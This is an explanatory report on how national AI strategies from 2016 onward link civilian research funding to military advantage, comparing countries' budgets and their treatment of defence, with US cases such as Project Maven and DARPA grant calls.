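# How national AI strategies link civilian research funding to military advantage

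## What a national AI strategy is, and how civilian research can serve the military

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's goals, priorities and often funding for artificial intelligence (AI). AI means computer systems that do work once thought to need human intelligence, such as recognising what is in a photograph or translating a text. The first national AI strategy came out in 2016. By January 2020, 27 countries and the European Union had published one, according to *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020), a survey from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR.

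Much of what the strategies promise is civilian research funding, which is public research money from bodies outside the defence ministry, such as science agencies and research ministries. Armed forces want the same technology. Software that finds a car in a street photograph can, with some work, find one in a picture from a drone. A series of steps must succeed before a state that pays for the civilian software gets the military version and gains an advantage over other states from it, and any of those steps can fail.

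### What counts as a strategy, and who writes it

National AI strategies take the form of white papers, websites, task force reports or budget announcements. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), the first edition of the CIFAR survey, counted only coordinated sets of AI policies, leaving out single projects and broad innovation plans that merely mention AI. By that test, the United States had no strategy in November 2018, although its government had published an AI research plan two years earlier. Russia had none either. Dutton noted that both countries funded substantial AI research through their militaries, so the lack of a strategy is weak evidence that a country lacks military AI work. The survey sorts the contents of 18 strategies into eight policy areas, from scientific research to social inclusion, but defence is not one of them.

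Civilian ministries usually write national AI strategies. In the European Union, ministries for digitalisation, innovation, the economy or research typically lead, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. Governments also bring in outsiders. The British government commissioned a review from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and a former IBM executive, Jerome Pesenti, and adopted many of its recommendations in the final strategy. France's strategy rests largely on a report by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani. In China the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, though Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, saw the science ministry and its allied agencies as the driving force.

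The American plan of October 2016 came from a more mixed group. Its task force had two chairs, one from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science, and one from IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Officials from the National Institutes of Health and the space agency NASA sat beside officials from the National Security Agency and from DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense (DoD). (The DoD has also gone by the name Department of War since September 2025.)

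### Neither a budget nor a law

A national AI strategy states what a government intends to do, but money becomes available only when a legislature votes for it, and the plans and the funding can differ greatly. Kung recorded that Germany's 2018 strategy had €500 million in the 2019 federal budget and an "intention" to reach €3 billion by 2025. Of the 18 strategies that Dutton examined, nine came with funding and nine were guiding documents for later policy. Most of the 16 strategies that followed, up to January 2020, had no new money or had it for only a few measures. Many strategies still lacked dedicated funding at the end of 2024, when the OECD found that 24 of the 27 EU member states had a strategy but only 12 had a dedicated budget for one.

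A strategy also does not bind people and agencies the way a law does. According to the covering letter to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the plan defines no research agenda for any single agency, and each agency continues to follow its own mission, authority and budget. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, likewise treats published strategies as evidence of "policy intent rather than actual progress".

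Strategies that serve mainly as guiding documents can still lead to real investment. Rogier Creemers, one of the analysts who translated the Chinese plan, compared it to a Santa's list, with many wishes and little method, but he also argued that officials had put real political capital into it and that considerable resources would follow. Some had followed by the end of 2018, when Dutton, who had classed the plan as a guiding document, reported an AI industrial park worth US$2 billion.

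These are the main strategies with their dates of publication, as Dutton, Kung and Creemers and colleagues give them, together with the American plan of 2016:

- October 2016: United States, National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan
- March 2017: Canada, Pan-Canadian AI Strategy
- July 2017: China, New Generation AI Development Plan
- March 2018: France, national AI strategy
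- April 2018: United Kingdom, AI Sector Deal
- November 2018: Germany, AI Made in Germany
- December 2018: European Union, Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence
- February 2019: United States, American AI Initiative
- October 2019: Russia, National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence

### Why 2016

The timing is mostly due to deep learning, a family of methods in which neural networks with many layers learn from examples. The National Science and Technology Council counted a six-fold rise between 2013 and 2015 in journal articles that mentioned it, and dated the first better-than-human results in image and speech recognition to 2015. Universities and companies did this work, and venture capital for AI start-ups quadrupled in a single year. Governments saw a chance of large economic gains and a danger of missing it. They also saw research that companies would not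 fund because its benefits would spread to everyone, and the American strategy was required to concentrate on that research. Defence ministries needed access to the leading work, which was happening outside their laboratories. The work has since shifted further towards companies, which produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, while academia produced one.

### Kinds of research, and technology with two uses

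Research statistics divide research and development (R and D) into three types, defined in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the standard guide for statisticians. The definitions matter because "research funding" can mean very different things.

Basic research seeks new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view", as when a mathematician studies why deep neural networks learn at all. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim, such as finding which kind of network best detects small objects in overhead images. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, to create or improve a product or process. An example is building and testing a program that marks vehicles in live video for an analyst.

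The OECD classifies a project by how soon its results will be used and how wide the range of possible uses is. More fundamental work has a wider range. The manual also warns against treating the three types as a fixed sequence, because development work can raise questions for basic research, and basic research can lead directly to a product. Work that is no longer novel does not count as R and D, however much it costs, which matters for defence budgets. For example, flying extra airframes of a finished bomber design to fit it into an air defence system is not R and D.

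Dual-use technology can serve both civilian and military purposes. When military technology moves into civilian use, as satellite navigation did when it passed from the US armed forces into cars and telephones, the process is called spin-off. The reverse is called spin-on. Deep learning has mostly been spin-on, so a research ministry's AI strategy can matter to the military.

### From a research grant to use in the field

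Civilian research funding can lead to military capability in five steps. Public money pays for research. The research produces results and trained people. Companies hire the people and turn the results into products. The military buys the products or pays to have them adapted. Units then use the products in the field.

The strategies act mainly on the early part of this chain. Canada's strategy set up three research institutes, and South Korea's promised five new research centres and six graduate programmes to train 5,000 specialists. The trained people may matter as much as the papers, since graduates can take their knowledge to a company, a university or a defence laboratory. Real cases don't always follow the chain, for instance when a defence ministry pays a university directly instead of going through a civilian funder.

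Image recognition has moved from university research through commercial development to military use. The US federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, and university laboratories helped advance computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with pictures. Companies then invested far more. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* quotes Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel, who in 2017 called the state of the art "stunning". He credited researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, along with $36 billion of commercial investment in the previous year. Cukor did not say how much of the university work relied on public grants, so the example is stronger evidence that research led to commercial and military use than that public funding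 produced the research.

Cukor ran Project Maven, the team that was to bring this technology into military intelligence. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it with a memo of 26 April 2017, according to C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018). The DoD was collecting millions of hours of video, much more than its analysts could watch. Maven was to use software to pick out objects of interest, initially in 38 classes, so that one analyst could do two or three times as much work. Google was among the companies that helped, according to eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images*.

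The department needed suitable training images as well as a good algorithm. A neural network learns from labelled examples, and ordinary photographs show few cars from above. Government analysts and engineers therefore cleaned up the department's own footage, and a data-labelling company helped staff label the images on both classified and open computer networks. The department bought graphics processors to train the neural networks and held a competition among vendors for the algorithms. Congress provided money within two months of the founding memo, and the system reached the battlefield in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from the intelligence staff who used it against the Islamic State. Praise from users is weaker evidence than a measured error rate, but it does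 show that the software was in use within a year.

### Where the chain can break

Researchers can refuse to do military work. Within a year of Maven's founding, Google's employees and then the public learned details of the company's part in it, and a dispute began over whether technology companies should build algorithms for war at all. How far a refusal sets the military back depends on who else can do the work. Losing one of several companies that sell comparable software causes a delay, but the setback may be much greater if the best people in a narrow field all decline.

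Laws or grant terms can forbid the transfer of civilian research to military use. For example, a funder may require that a project serve only civilian purposes. This condition is weak for basic research because it binds only the grant holder. Scientists usually publish the results of such research, so anyone can read them, including a foreign army.

The military may also be unable to buy software quickly enough. Most American defence programmes take years or even decades to reach the battlefield, as the article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted, and by then their software may be long out of date. Defence purchasing suits goods that a supplier can finish, deliver and be paid for. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor said. Maven avoided the usual process by using rapid purchasing powers, which gave it about 36 months to work out what the government should do itself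 and what it should leave to industry. It also began as a team of six with the backing of the department's second-highest official. Few programmes have these advantages, so Maven's speed is a poor guide to how fast an ordinary one would go.

The last weak point is adoption capacity, the ability of an armed force to turn available technology into working equipment, training and tactics. By Cukor's account, Maven needed data in usable order, computing power, software engineers and an interface between the program and its human operator before it could send anything to a combat zone, and then upkeep for as long as the algorithm stayed in service. None of this comes with a research result, so two armed forces with access to the same published methods and commercial products could end up with very different capabilities, depending on how well each does this work.

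The difficulty remains even when a government orders the two sectors to cooperate. China's 2017 plan calls for civilian and military users to share resources and advances under the policy of military-civil fusion. Elsa Kania, who analysed that part of the plan with Creemers and colleagues, expected the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to draw on whatever the civilian side produced. But she cautioned that transferring a breakthrough from one side to the other would "not necessarily be straightforward".

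## What the strategies of 2016 to 2019 promised for research and for defence

Nearly all the national AI strategies of 2016 to 2019 call for more specialists, more basic research, better access to data and wider use of AI by companies. They differ much more in their funding for these aims and in their treatment of the armed forces. China's plan has a section on military use, the American and French governments dealt with it mainly in separate defence documents, and Canada's announcement does not mention it.

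### Research priorities

The American plan of October 2016 set seven priorities for federal money:

1. long-term AI research
2. methods that let people and AI systems work together
3. the ethical, legal and social implications of AI
4. the safety and security of AI systems
5. shared public datasets and places to test AI
6. standards and benchmarks for measuring AI
7. a better understanding of how many AI researchers the country needs

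The plan had to concentrate on work that companies would not pay for, so the National Science and Technology Council wanted federal money to go to long-term research and to fields with no consumer market, such as public health, social welfare, criminal justice, environmental protection and national security. Defence fits into this civilian research plan without any special military argument, because the consumer market does not serve the armed forces either.

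Each agency kept its own agenda, so the plan's seven priorities could cover both a mathematician's grant from the National Science Foundation and a weapons-related project at DARPA. The plan set no policy on how anyone may use AI.

President Donald Trump's order of 11 February 2019 launched the American AI Initiative, and an update of the 2016 research plan followed in June. The government had asked the public what to change and received nearly 50 responses. No respondent called for dropping a priority, but many wanted the government to work more closely with companies because private AI research was growing so fast. The update therefore added an eighth priority, partnerships between government, universities and industry. Its stated purpose is to produce breakthroughs and "rapidly transition those breakthroughs into capabilities". The 2016 plan had dealt mostly with the early steps between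 a research grant and use in the field, and the new priority covers the later ones.

China's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 covers far more than research. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that its subjects range from microchips to care for the elderly and software for judges. The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

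The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Its plan set out a research programme to address those gaps, in a structure labelled "1+N". The "1" is a new megaproject for basic theory and widely shared technologies, among them learning from big data, combining human and machine intelligence, coordinating swarms and controlling unmanned vehicles. The "N" stands for national programmes that mostly existed already, in fields such as chips, brain science and quantum computing, and for the grants of the National Natural Science Foundation. These were to give more support to AI. Because the strategy also works through existing programmes, it is hard to separate from ordinary science funding.

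Five months later the industry ministry turned part of the plan into measurable goals for 2020, which appear in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Chips for neural networks were to reach 128 trillion calculations per second, translation between Chinese and English was to be more than 85% accurate, and drones were to avoid obstacles and fly by themselves in complex surroundings. The precise drone target concerned consumer models, but software that steers a camera drone between trees would also help a military one, so a strategy can support dual-use technology without mentioning an army.

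Canada's strategy, from March 2017, is much narrower. CIFAR ran it, and the first goal in its *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is to increase the number of outstanding AI researchers and skilled graduates. The money went to university research chairs, graduate training and three institutes in Edmonton, Montréal and Toronto. The plan lists no technologies to develop, and the researchers chose their own subjects.

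Japan's strategy, from the same month, is organised around uses of AI. Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Japan AI Strategy* lists four areas: productivity; health, medical care and welfare; mobility; and information security. Three public research centres were to do most of the work. In the strategy's three-phase roadmap, AI first spreads within separate industries, then comes into general public use, and finally joins those industries into one system. The four areas fit the problems of an ageing and shrinking population and deteriorating infrastructure that Japan's Cabinet Office described in the next strategy, in 2019.

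European governments mixed the two approaches. President Emmanuel Macron's priorities for France were research, open data, and ethical and social questions, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research. Britain's AI Sector Deal was an agreement between the government and more than 50 companies and organisations. Its main promises included 1,000 new government-funded PhDs. Germany planned at least 100 new professorships. The European Union's Coordinated Plan asked every member state to have a national strategy by mid-2019, and at least seven had one when the European Council on Foreign Relations published *Machine politics* that summer.

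South Korea's strategy of May 2018 combined the research centres and graduate programmes already mentioned with a research competition modelled on DARPA's prize contests. In India, the government think tank NITI Aayog published a discussion paper in June 2018 that focused on health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. Russia's strategy, which President Vladimir Putin approved by decree in October 2019, runs to 2030 and covers research, software, data, computing hardware, training and regulation.

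### What the announced sums counted

The sums in these documents measure different things, so ranking countries by announced money would be misleading. The American figure of $1.1 billion for 2015 is past spending, not a promise of new money. It also excludes classified work, so it doesn't show how much the military and intelligence agencies were spending in total.

*Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019) sets no funding amount. Under the order, agencies that fund research "shall budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate". Each year, within 90 days of receiving their money, they had to name the programmes that would get priority and estimate the spending on each. This made AI spending easier to count but left the amount to the agencies and Congress. As the National Law Review reported, an official told the Associated Press that the plan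 had no funding details and that Congress would have to approve the money.

China's figures are the largest and the easiest to misread. They are targets for the size of an industry, in yuan:

- by 2020, more than 150 billion for the core AI industry and more than 1 trillion with related industries
- by 2025, more than 400 billion and more than 5 trillion
- by 2030, more than 1 trillion and more than 10 trillion

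Meeting the core targets exactly would take growth of about 22% a year in the first five years and 20% a year in the next five. The targets are not for government spending. To fund the plan, the State Council told officials to "fully use existing finances", draw in private investment through joint funds, and let the market play the main part in deciding where the money went. The plan includes no budget figure for the new megaproject.

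Canada made the simplest promise. Its 2017 budget proposed C$125 million over five years for the strategy (Department of Finance Canada, *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, 2017), or C$25 million a year. This was a small sum even for one field of science, and all of it went to research and training.

The UK government (2018) advertised an AI deal worth almost £1 billion, but only about a third of that was newly allocated public money. Feldman (2018), in *UK Commits a Billion Pounds to AI Development*, divided the £945 million total into £603 million of new money and £342 million from existing budgets. Companies promised almost £300 million of the new money, and the government promised a little more than £300 million.

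In March 2018 France announced €1.5 billion for AI over the president's five-year term, or about €300 million a year. Nearly €400 million of it was for calls for research projects and "breakthrough" innovation contests. The same month, the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, promised to raise military AI spending to €100 million a year. Army Technology conflated the two figures, describing the rise as "a total of €1.5bn" of public investment by 2022. The €1.5 billion cannot be the military budget, since five years at €100 million would make €500 million. The research ministry presented it as the president's general AI programme.

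Germany's figure of €3 billion by 2025 was partly a statement of intent. South Korea announced 2.2 trillion won, about US$2 billion, over five years. The European Commission raised its own AI research spending to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020 and set a goal of €20 billion a year for the following decade. That goal includes private investment and the budgets of the member states, so the Commission could encourage that spending but not deliver it alone. The Japanese, Indian and Russian documents set no overall budget.

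### Where the armed forces appear

The American plan of 2016 presents defence as one benefit of AI among several. Its chapter on the possible gains from AI covers prosperity, education and quality of life, and ends with national and homeland security. The security examples include software that searches intelligence data for an adversary's habits, and digital systems that reduce casualties on the battlefield. None of the plan's seven priorities is military, but defence and intelligence agencies helped write it. The task force included members from IARPA, DARPA and the National Security Agency, and the acknowledgements name contributors from the DoD and the Naval Research Laboratory.

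By 2019 the defence agencies had a larger place in both the committees and the text. The director of DARPA was one of three co-chairs of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the senior body for federal AI research, and the writing team had members from the Navy, the Air Force's research office and IARPA. The National Science and Technology Council's update used military programmes as models. Its examples of long-term basic research include a DARPA campaign on more reliable AI and a programme in which DARPA and the National Science Foundation, a civilian body, jointly fund work on chips for machine learning. The list of examples for the new partnership priority begins with the Defense Innovation Unit, a DoD office that gives companies short pilot contracts, which any part of the department can follow with larger contracts.

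The presidential order also told the defence secretary and the heads of several civilian agencies to give AI work priority on government supercomputers. The national security adviser had 120 days to organise a plan for protecting American AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", and could classify it. The DoD's own AI strategy describes how the armed forces would use AI, which neither the order nor the research plan does. The department published a summary of its strategy the day after the president signed the order.

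China included the military in its civilian plan. "Strengthen military-civilian integration" is one of the plan's six main tasks, and national defence is among the fields of use it lists for both 2025 and 2030. The State Council wanted AI to support military command and equipment, and it encouraged civilian researchers to join major defence projects. The task takes up only one paragraph of a very long document, and Creemers, in an analysis written with colleagues, warned foreign readers that military modernisation was one goal among others, such as containing the rising cost of health care and easing traffic in the largest cities. But that paragraph instructs universities, companies and the defence industry to cooperate, and the American research plans contain no comparable instruction.

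South Korea's plan has a smaller provision of the same kind, which lists national defence alongside medicine and public safety as a field for large publicly funded AI projects.

In France, Villani's 2018 report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, recommended four priority sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. The armed forces ministry was involved through an engineer from the state's arms procurement agency, who was on the report's team. In September 2019 the ministry published a detailed military plan, whose English title is *Artificial Intelligence in Support of Defence*. It covers intelligence, decision support for commanders, combat in which aircraft and vehicles share data, cyber defence, logistics and robots. It sets up a coordination unit and an ethics committee, and it rules out leaving a decision to kill to a fully autonomous machine. The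 plan's funding was the €100 million a year that Parly had promised. Her ministry had already started a study of AI for combat aircraft and a defence innovation agency open to civilian start-ups, so France had its own route for bringing civilian technology into military use.

*Machine politics* (Franke, 2019) found that the French strategy includes a focus on military and security matters, while the German one "almost completely neglects this area". *Not smart enough*, published later in 2019 by the European Council on Foreign Relations, put the two countries at opposite ends of the range of European views. French leaders regarded AI as part of a contest between powers, while German leaders saw it as an economic and social question. The think tank wanted European governments to do more on military AI, so "neglects" is a criticism as well as a description, but the contrast between the documents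 holds whether or not one agrees.

The EU's plan concentrated on research, data, skills and ethics, and its €1.5 billion came from a research programme that funded only work with a civilian focus. Franke judged the EU "largely uninterested in AI's geopolitical importance". Britain's deal was likewise about industry, universities and jobs, and the British defence ministry did not publish its first AI strategy until June 2022.

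Canada's 2017 announcement promises jobs for the middle class and benefits in sectors from agriculture to financial services, but contains nothing on defence. None of the four areas in Japan's strategy is military, though information security comes closest.

India's discussion paper is about social and economic development, as its slogan "AI for All" suggests. The defence ministry separately set up an AI task force under the chairman of the Tata industrial group in February 2018, received its recommendations that June, and created a Defence AI Council in 2019. Russia's 2019 strategy contains almost nothing on the armed forces, although Russia had a large military AI effort. In March 2018, its defence ministry held a conference with the education and science ministry and the Academy of Sciences, which produced a ten-point plan that included a proposal for a joint AI consortium.

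### Three ways of dealing with defence

The strategies fall into three groups by where governments set out their plans for military AI. China and South Korea included military use in the civilian plan. The United States, France, India and Russia left most military planning to a separate defence document or body. Canada, Japan, Britain, Germany and the EU published little or nothing on defence in these years.

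The American research plans are one of several borderline cases. They belong with the strategies that treat defence separately, because their passages on the military contain examples and hopes, while the instructions for the armed forces are in the DoD's document. But they mention national security often enough that one could group them with China's, and the 2019 update brought the United States closer to the Chinese pattern by making the rapid transfer of results to users, including the DoD, a priority of the civilian plan.

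France's civilian strategy rests on a report that names defence as a priority sector, so the 2018 documents alone make France look similar to South Korea. But the 2019 report sets out the defence ministry's own programme, funding and rules. South Korea, by contrast, commits a civilian research plan to military projects, though its provision on defence is brief.

Russia is the hardest country to classify. Its ten-point plan came from a conference and is weaker than a formal defence strategy. On a strict reading, Russia would join the countries with little or nothing on defence, which would be misleading because much of its AI research ran through the military. India is also hard to classify, because its defence ministry had a task force and a council but had published no full strategy.

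The classification covers only what the strategies say, so it does not measure military effort. Britain's Sector Deal dealt with PhDs and start-ups, for example, while the country's defence laboratories were working on AI. A government may leave defence out because it has no military plans, because another ministry is in charge, or because the subject is unpopular with voters and scientists. A published civilian strategy rarely shows which reason applied. An explicit order to share research between civilian and military bodies is the easiest link to see, but of the eleven governments compared here, only China's gave one in its national strategy.

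### What guides policy in 2025 and 2026

Most of these documents now have successors. In the United States, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 guides policy and treats civilian research and military use together. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, the plan states, "The United States must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces". It also calls for a proving ground at the DoD for testing autonomous systems. The White House science office led the drafting and oversees the work. Its director, Michael Kratsios, signed the 2019 research update and later served as acting head of research and engineering at the DoD, according to the House Science Committee (2026). By the same test, the 2025 plan would put the United States among the countries that write military use into the national strategy.

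China's 2017 plan still runs to 2030, and in August 2025 the State Council added guidelines, called "AI Plus", for using AI across the economy. Canada replaced its strategy on 4 June 2026 with "AI for All", which includes more than C$2 billion in spending, some of it announced earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). Britain has withdrawn the Sector Deal, and the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* page now directs readers to the Modern Industrial Strategy of June 2025. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 covers AI specifically.

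French AI policy falls under the France 2030 investment plan, in which the OECD counted about €1 billion for AI between 2022 and 2025. Germany's main document is the High-Tech Agenda of July 2025, and the EU's is the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. Japan adopted a Basic Plan for AI in December 2025, India runs the IndiaAI Mission of March 2024, and Russia still uses its 2019 strategy, which Putin revised in February 2024.

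The table sets out the original strategies, with the sums that governments announced at the time.

| Strategy | Main research aims | Announced money | Place of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 plan, 2019 order and update | Long-term research, safety, data, standards, workforce; partnerships from 2019 | No new sum; $1.1 billion already spent in 2015 (unclassified) | Separate defence strategy (2018); national security is also a goal of the civilian plan |
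| China, 2017 | Basic theory, chips, autonomous systems, wide industrial use | No total; industry targets of 1 trillion yuan (core) and 10 trillion (with related industries) by 2030 | Written into the civilian plan |
| Canada, 2017 | Researchers, graduates, three institutes | C$125 million over five years | Nothing |
| Japan, 2017 | Productivity, health, mobility, information security | No total | Little or nothing |
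| France, 2018 | Research, open data, ethics | €1.5 billion over five years; €100 million a year for military AI, announced separately | Separate defence report (2019); defence is also a priority sector in the Villani report |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | PhDs, research, industry | £945 million, about a third of it new public money | Little or nothing until 2022 |
| South Korea, 2018 | Specialists, research centres, public projects | 2.2 trillion won over five years | Written into the civilian plan, briefly |
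| India, 2018 | Health, agriculture, education, cities, transport | No total | Separate defence task force and council |
| Germany, 2018 | Professorships, research, use by industry | €3 billion by 2025, partly an intention | Little or nothing |
| European Union, 2018 | Coordination, data, skills, ethics | €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020; goal of €20 billion a year including private money | Little or nothing |
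| Russia, 2019 | Research, software, data, hardware, training | No total | Separate ten-point plan (2018), weaker than a strategy |

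## United States: military grants to researchers and contracts with companies

The American civilian plans of 2016 and 2019 left the armed forces' own use of AI to the DoD. The DoD pays scientists to work on subjects of military interest at the same universities that civilian agencies support. It also buys software from companies, some of it built on published research that civilian agencies paid for.

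The Department of Defense set out how it would work with both researchers and companies in its 2018 AI strategy, and released a summary in February 2019. It described American companies and universities as the leaders in modern AI and sought to bring their work closer to its own needs. It promised academics stable, longer-term funding for research relevant to defence, so that the best would "remain in the business of educating the next generation of AI talent". It wanted its partnerships with industry to "align civilian AI leadership with defense challenges". Most of the uses it listed were everyday ones, such as analysing images, cutting paperwork and predicting when parts of an F-16 would need maintenance.

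### From a military problem to a research grant

A programme manager at DARPA, or at one of the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force, starts with a problem that existing methods cannot solve. The manager writes a call for proposals, often called a broad agency announcement, which the office publishes. Researchers submit a short outline and then a full proposal, and reviewers judge the science and its relevance to the DoD. The winners hire students, do the work and usually publish it. If the results look useful, the office can pay for applied research on the same subject, or a military laboratory or a company can develop them further.

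*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) describes a DARPA call from March 2010 that shows how officials break a military problem into research tasks. Soldiers needed to monitor a place without keeping someone there, so DARPA wanted a "smart camera" that an unmanned ground vehicle could carry. Computer vision could already recognise objects, so the call concentrated on actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint or a person leaving a building. The software was to learn these actions from a few labelled examples, work out what was normal in a scene, and send a text message when something unusual happened. It was also to infer what it could not see, for example that a box was probably still inside a building if a man had carried it in and come out without it.

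DARPA named this programme Mind's Eye. In September 2022 it published a call for ECOLE, a programme with a similar aim, except that a human analyst would work alongside the machine and teach it. DARPA evidently did not think the problem was solved after twelve years, but that doesn't prove Mind's Eye failed, because some of its work may have gone into other systems.

In September 2018 DARPA announced that it would invest more than $2 billion over several years in a campaign called AI Next. The sum covered existing programmes as well as new ones, so the increase in spending was smaller than the total. DARPA wanted to turn computers from specialised tools into partners in solving problems. One part of the campaign paid for AI that can explain its decisions to its users, which the DoD considered essential if troops were to know when to trust a machine.

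DoD budgets separate basic research, applied research and several later stages of development. According to Congressional Research Service figures cited by Widder and colleagues, basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the department's R&D money in 2022. Basic research received about a third as much as applied research, and therefore less than 2.5% of the total. Most of the rest went to prototypes and systems already in use.

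### What the calls for proposals ask for

Widder and colleagues examined how far grants labeled basic research serve military aims. They downloaded 46,175 grant calls from the US government's public grants database and kept the 9,292 from the DoD. They then discarded all but the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. The discarded files were mostly budgets, templates and instructions, though some Word files contained material about the grants.

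Three computer tools helped them find the calls worth reading. A search engine sorted the documents by keyword, date and agency. A clustering program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, such as the year, which let them follow one funding programme over time. A topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, sorted passages into 40 themes. The authors then read a selection closely, including three long-running series of basic research calls and documents from a search for "AI" among DARPA's calls, which returned 101 results. They based their conclusions on this reading, not on counts.

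They found that calls for basic research often point towards a military use. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, one of the DoD's main awards to university scientists, defines basic research as study without specific applications, but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. The programme also aims to train students for the defence workforce. An Army programme for historically Black colleges asked for research on laser sensing and suggested field artillery targeting as a use. Another call offered basic research money for networks of battlefield devices, with a path to applied funding later. Some Navy money covered basic and applied research in one call, with little distinction between them.

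In the long-running series of grant calls, the authors find a pattern they call "one small problem". An official praises a method's progress, then identifies an obstacle to using it in the field, and that obstacle becomes the reason for the next round of grants. In a 2021 call, for instance, an official praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems.

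The calls also followed academic trends, with techniques appearing in them soon after they became prominent in universities. In 2017 and 2018 officials complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls barred it. By 2024 the fellowship's sections on mathematics, neuroscience and materials science all stressed the importance of AI. The neuroscience section had changed the most. In 2016 it covered helping soldiers cope with lost sleep and too much data, and aiding recovery from brain injuries. Later versions kept the interest in data overload but otherwise focused on using the brain as a model for AI and connecting soldiers to AI systems. Widder and colleagues call this "mutual enlistment", because researchers' interests shape what the military asks for and military needs shape what researchers propose.

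A call for proposals records what an office hoped to fund, but not who applied, who won, what the winners did with the money or whether anything they made reached a military unit. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the awards would add to theirs, and they call their analysis indicative, not a full survey. They picked passages by judgement, so the paper gives no estimate of the share of basic research calls that mention a battlefield. They also did not compare the DoD's calls with those of civilian agencies. A scientist may add a paragraph about national security to suit the funder, in a proposal for work that would have gone ahead anyway. The paper is good evidence of what the DoD wants from basic research, but weak evidence that scientists changed their work in response.

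The authors also openly criticize military funding, but they quote the calls directly, and the quotations are evidence regardless of the authors' politics.

Universities set some limits of their own. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the DoD, requires by default that researchers be free to publish. It sends most restricted work to semi-independent units and allows it in academic departments only by exception. Its School of Computer Science distinguishes weapons research from other military research, but the second category includes Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle on which the university mounted no weapons. Some researchers turn down military money altogether, though funding offices can usually support other applicants instead. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has published his reasons for refusing it.

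### Project Maven after Google

Project Maven, the DoD's effort to find objects in drone video, was the first large test of how staff objections affect a company's military work. In spring 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and some resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A few days later, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other work with the military.

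Maven continued without Google. The software firm Palantir now sells the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, and US forces and NATO's military command for operations use it. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about the company, Poland signed a five-year deal for the system on 27 November 2026. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and has since returned to defence work. Google's withdrawal left the DoD without one supplier for a few years, a limited loss because several other firms could do image recognition.

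In 2018 the DoD created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to start similar AI projects in the rest of the armed forces. The centre was to choose a pressing problem and form a team of its own specialists and people who knew the subject. The team would hire a company or university to build a prototype, and the centre would help the Army, Navy and Air Force expand and maintain whatever worked. It left long-term research to DARPA and the military laboratories, but it was supposed to bring lessons from the field directly back to researchers, "dissolving the traditional sharp division between research and operations", in the words of the strategy. In 2022 the DoD merged the centre into a new Chief Digital and AI Office, which now runs most of the department-wide work on AI.

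### Agreements outside the normal rules

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of rules on how agencies must define what they want, compare offers and write contracts. Congress also lets the DoD use "other transaction" agreements, which are mostly free of those rules. An office describes a problem, companies propose solutions, and the two sides negotiate terms for a prototype, including who owns the intellectual property. If the prototype works, the DoD can under certain conditions move to production without a new competition. Companies don't need the special accounting systems that many government contracts require.

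The DoD reported in 2019 that its Defense Innovation Unit typically awarded pilot contracts in less than 90 days. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them. They saw the DoD as an attractive customer despite its contract rules, and they preferred agreements that both sides could negotiate, revise and sign quickly. Bowne was serving in the US armed forces and recommended wider use of other transactions. The finding is evidence against the idea that ethical objections are the main reason AI companies avoid working with the DoD, though a survey of managers may miss the views of engineers, who led the protest at Google.

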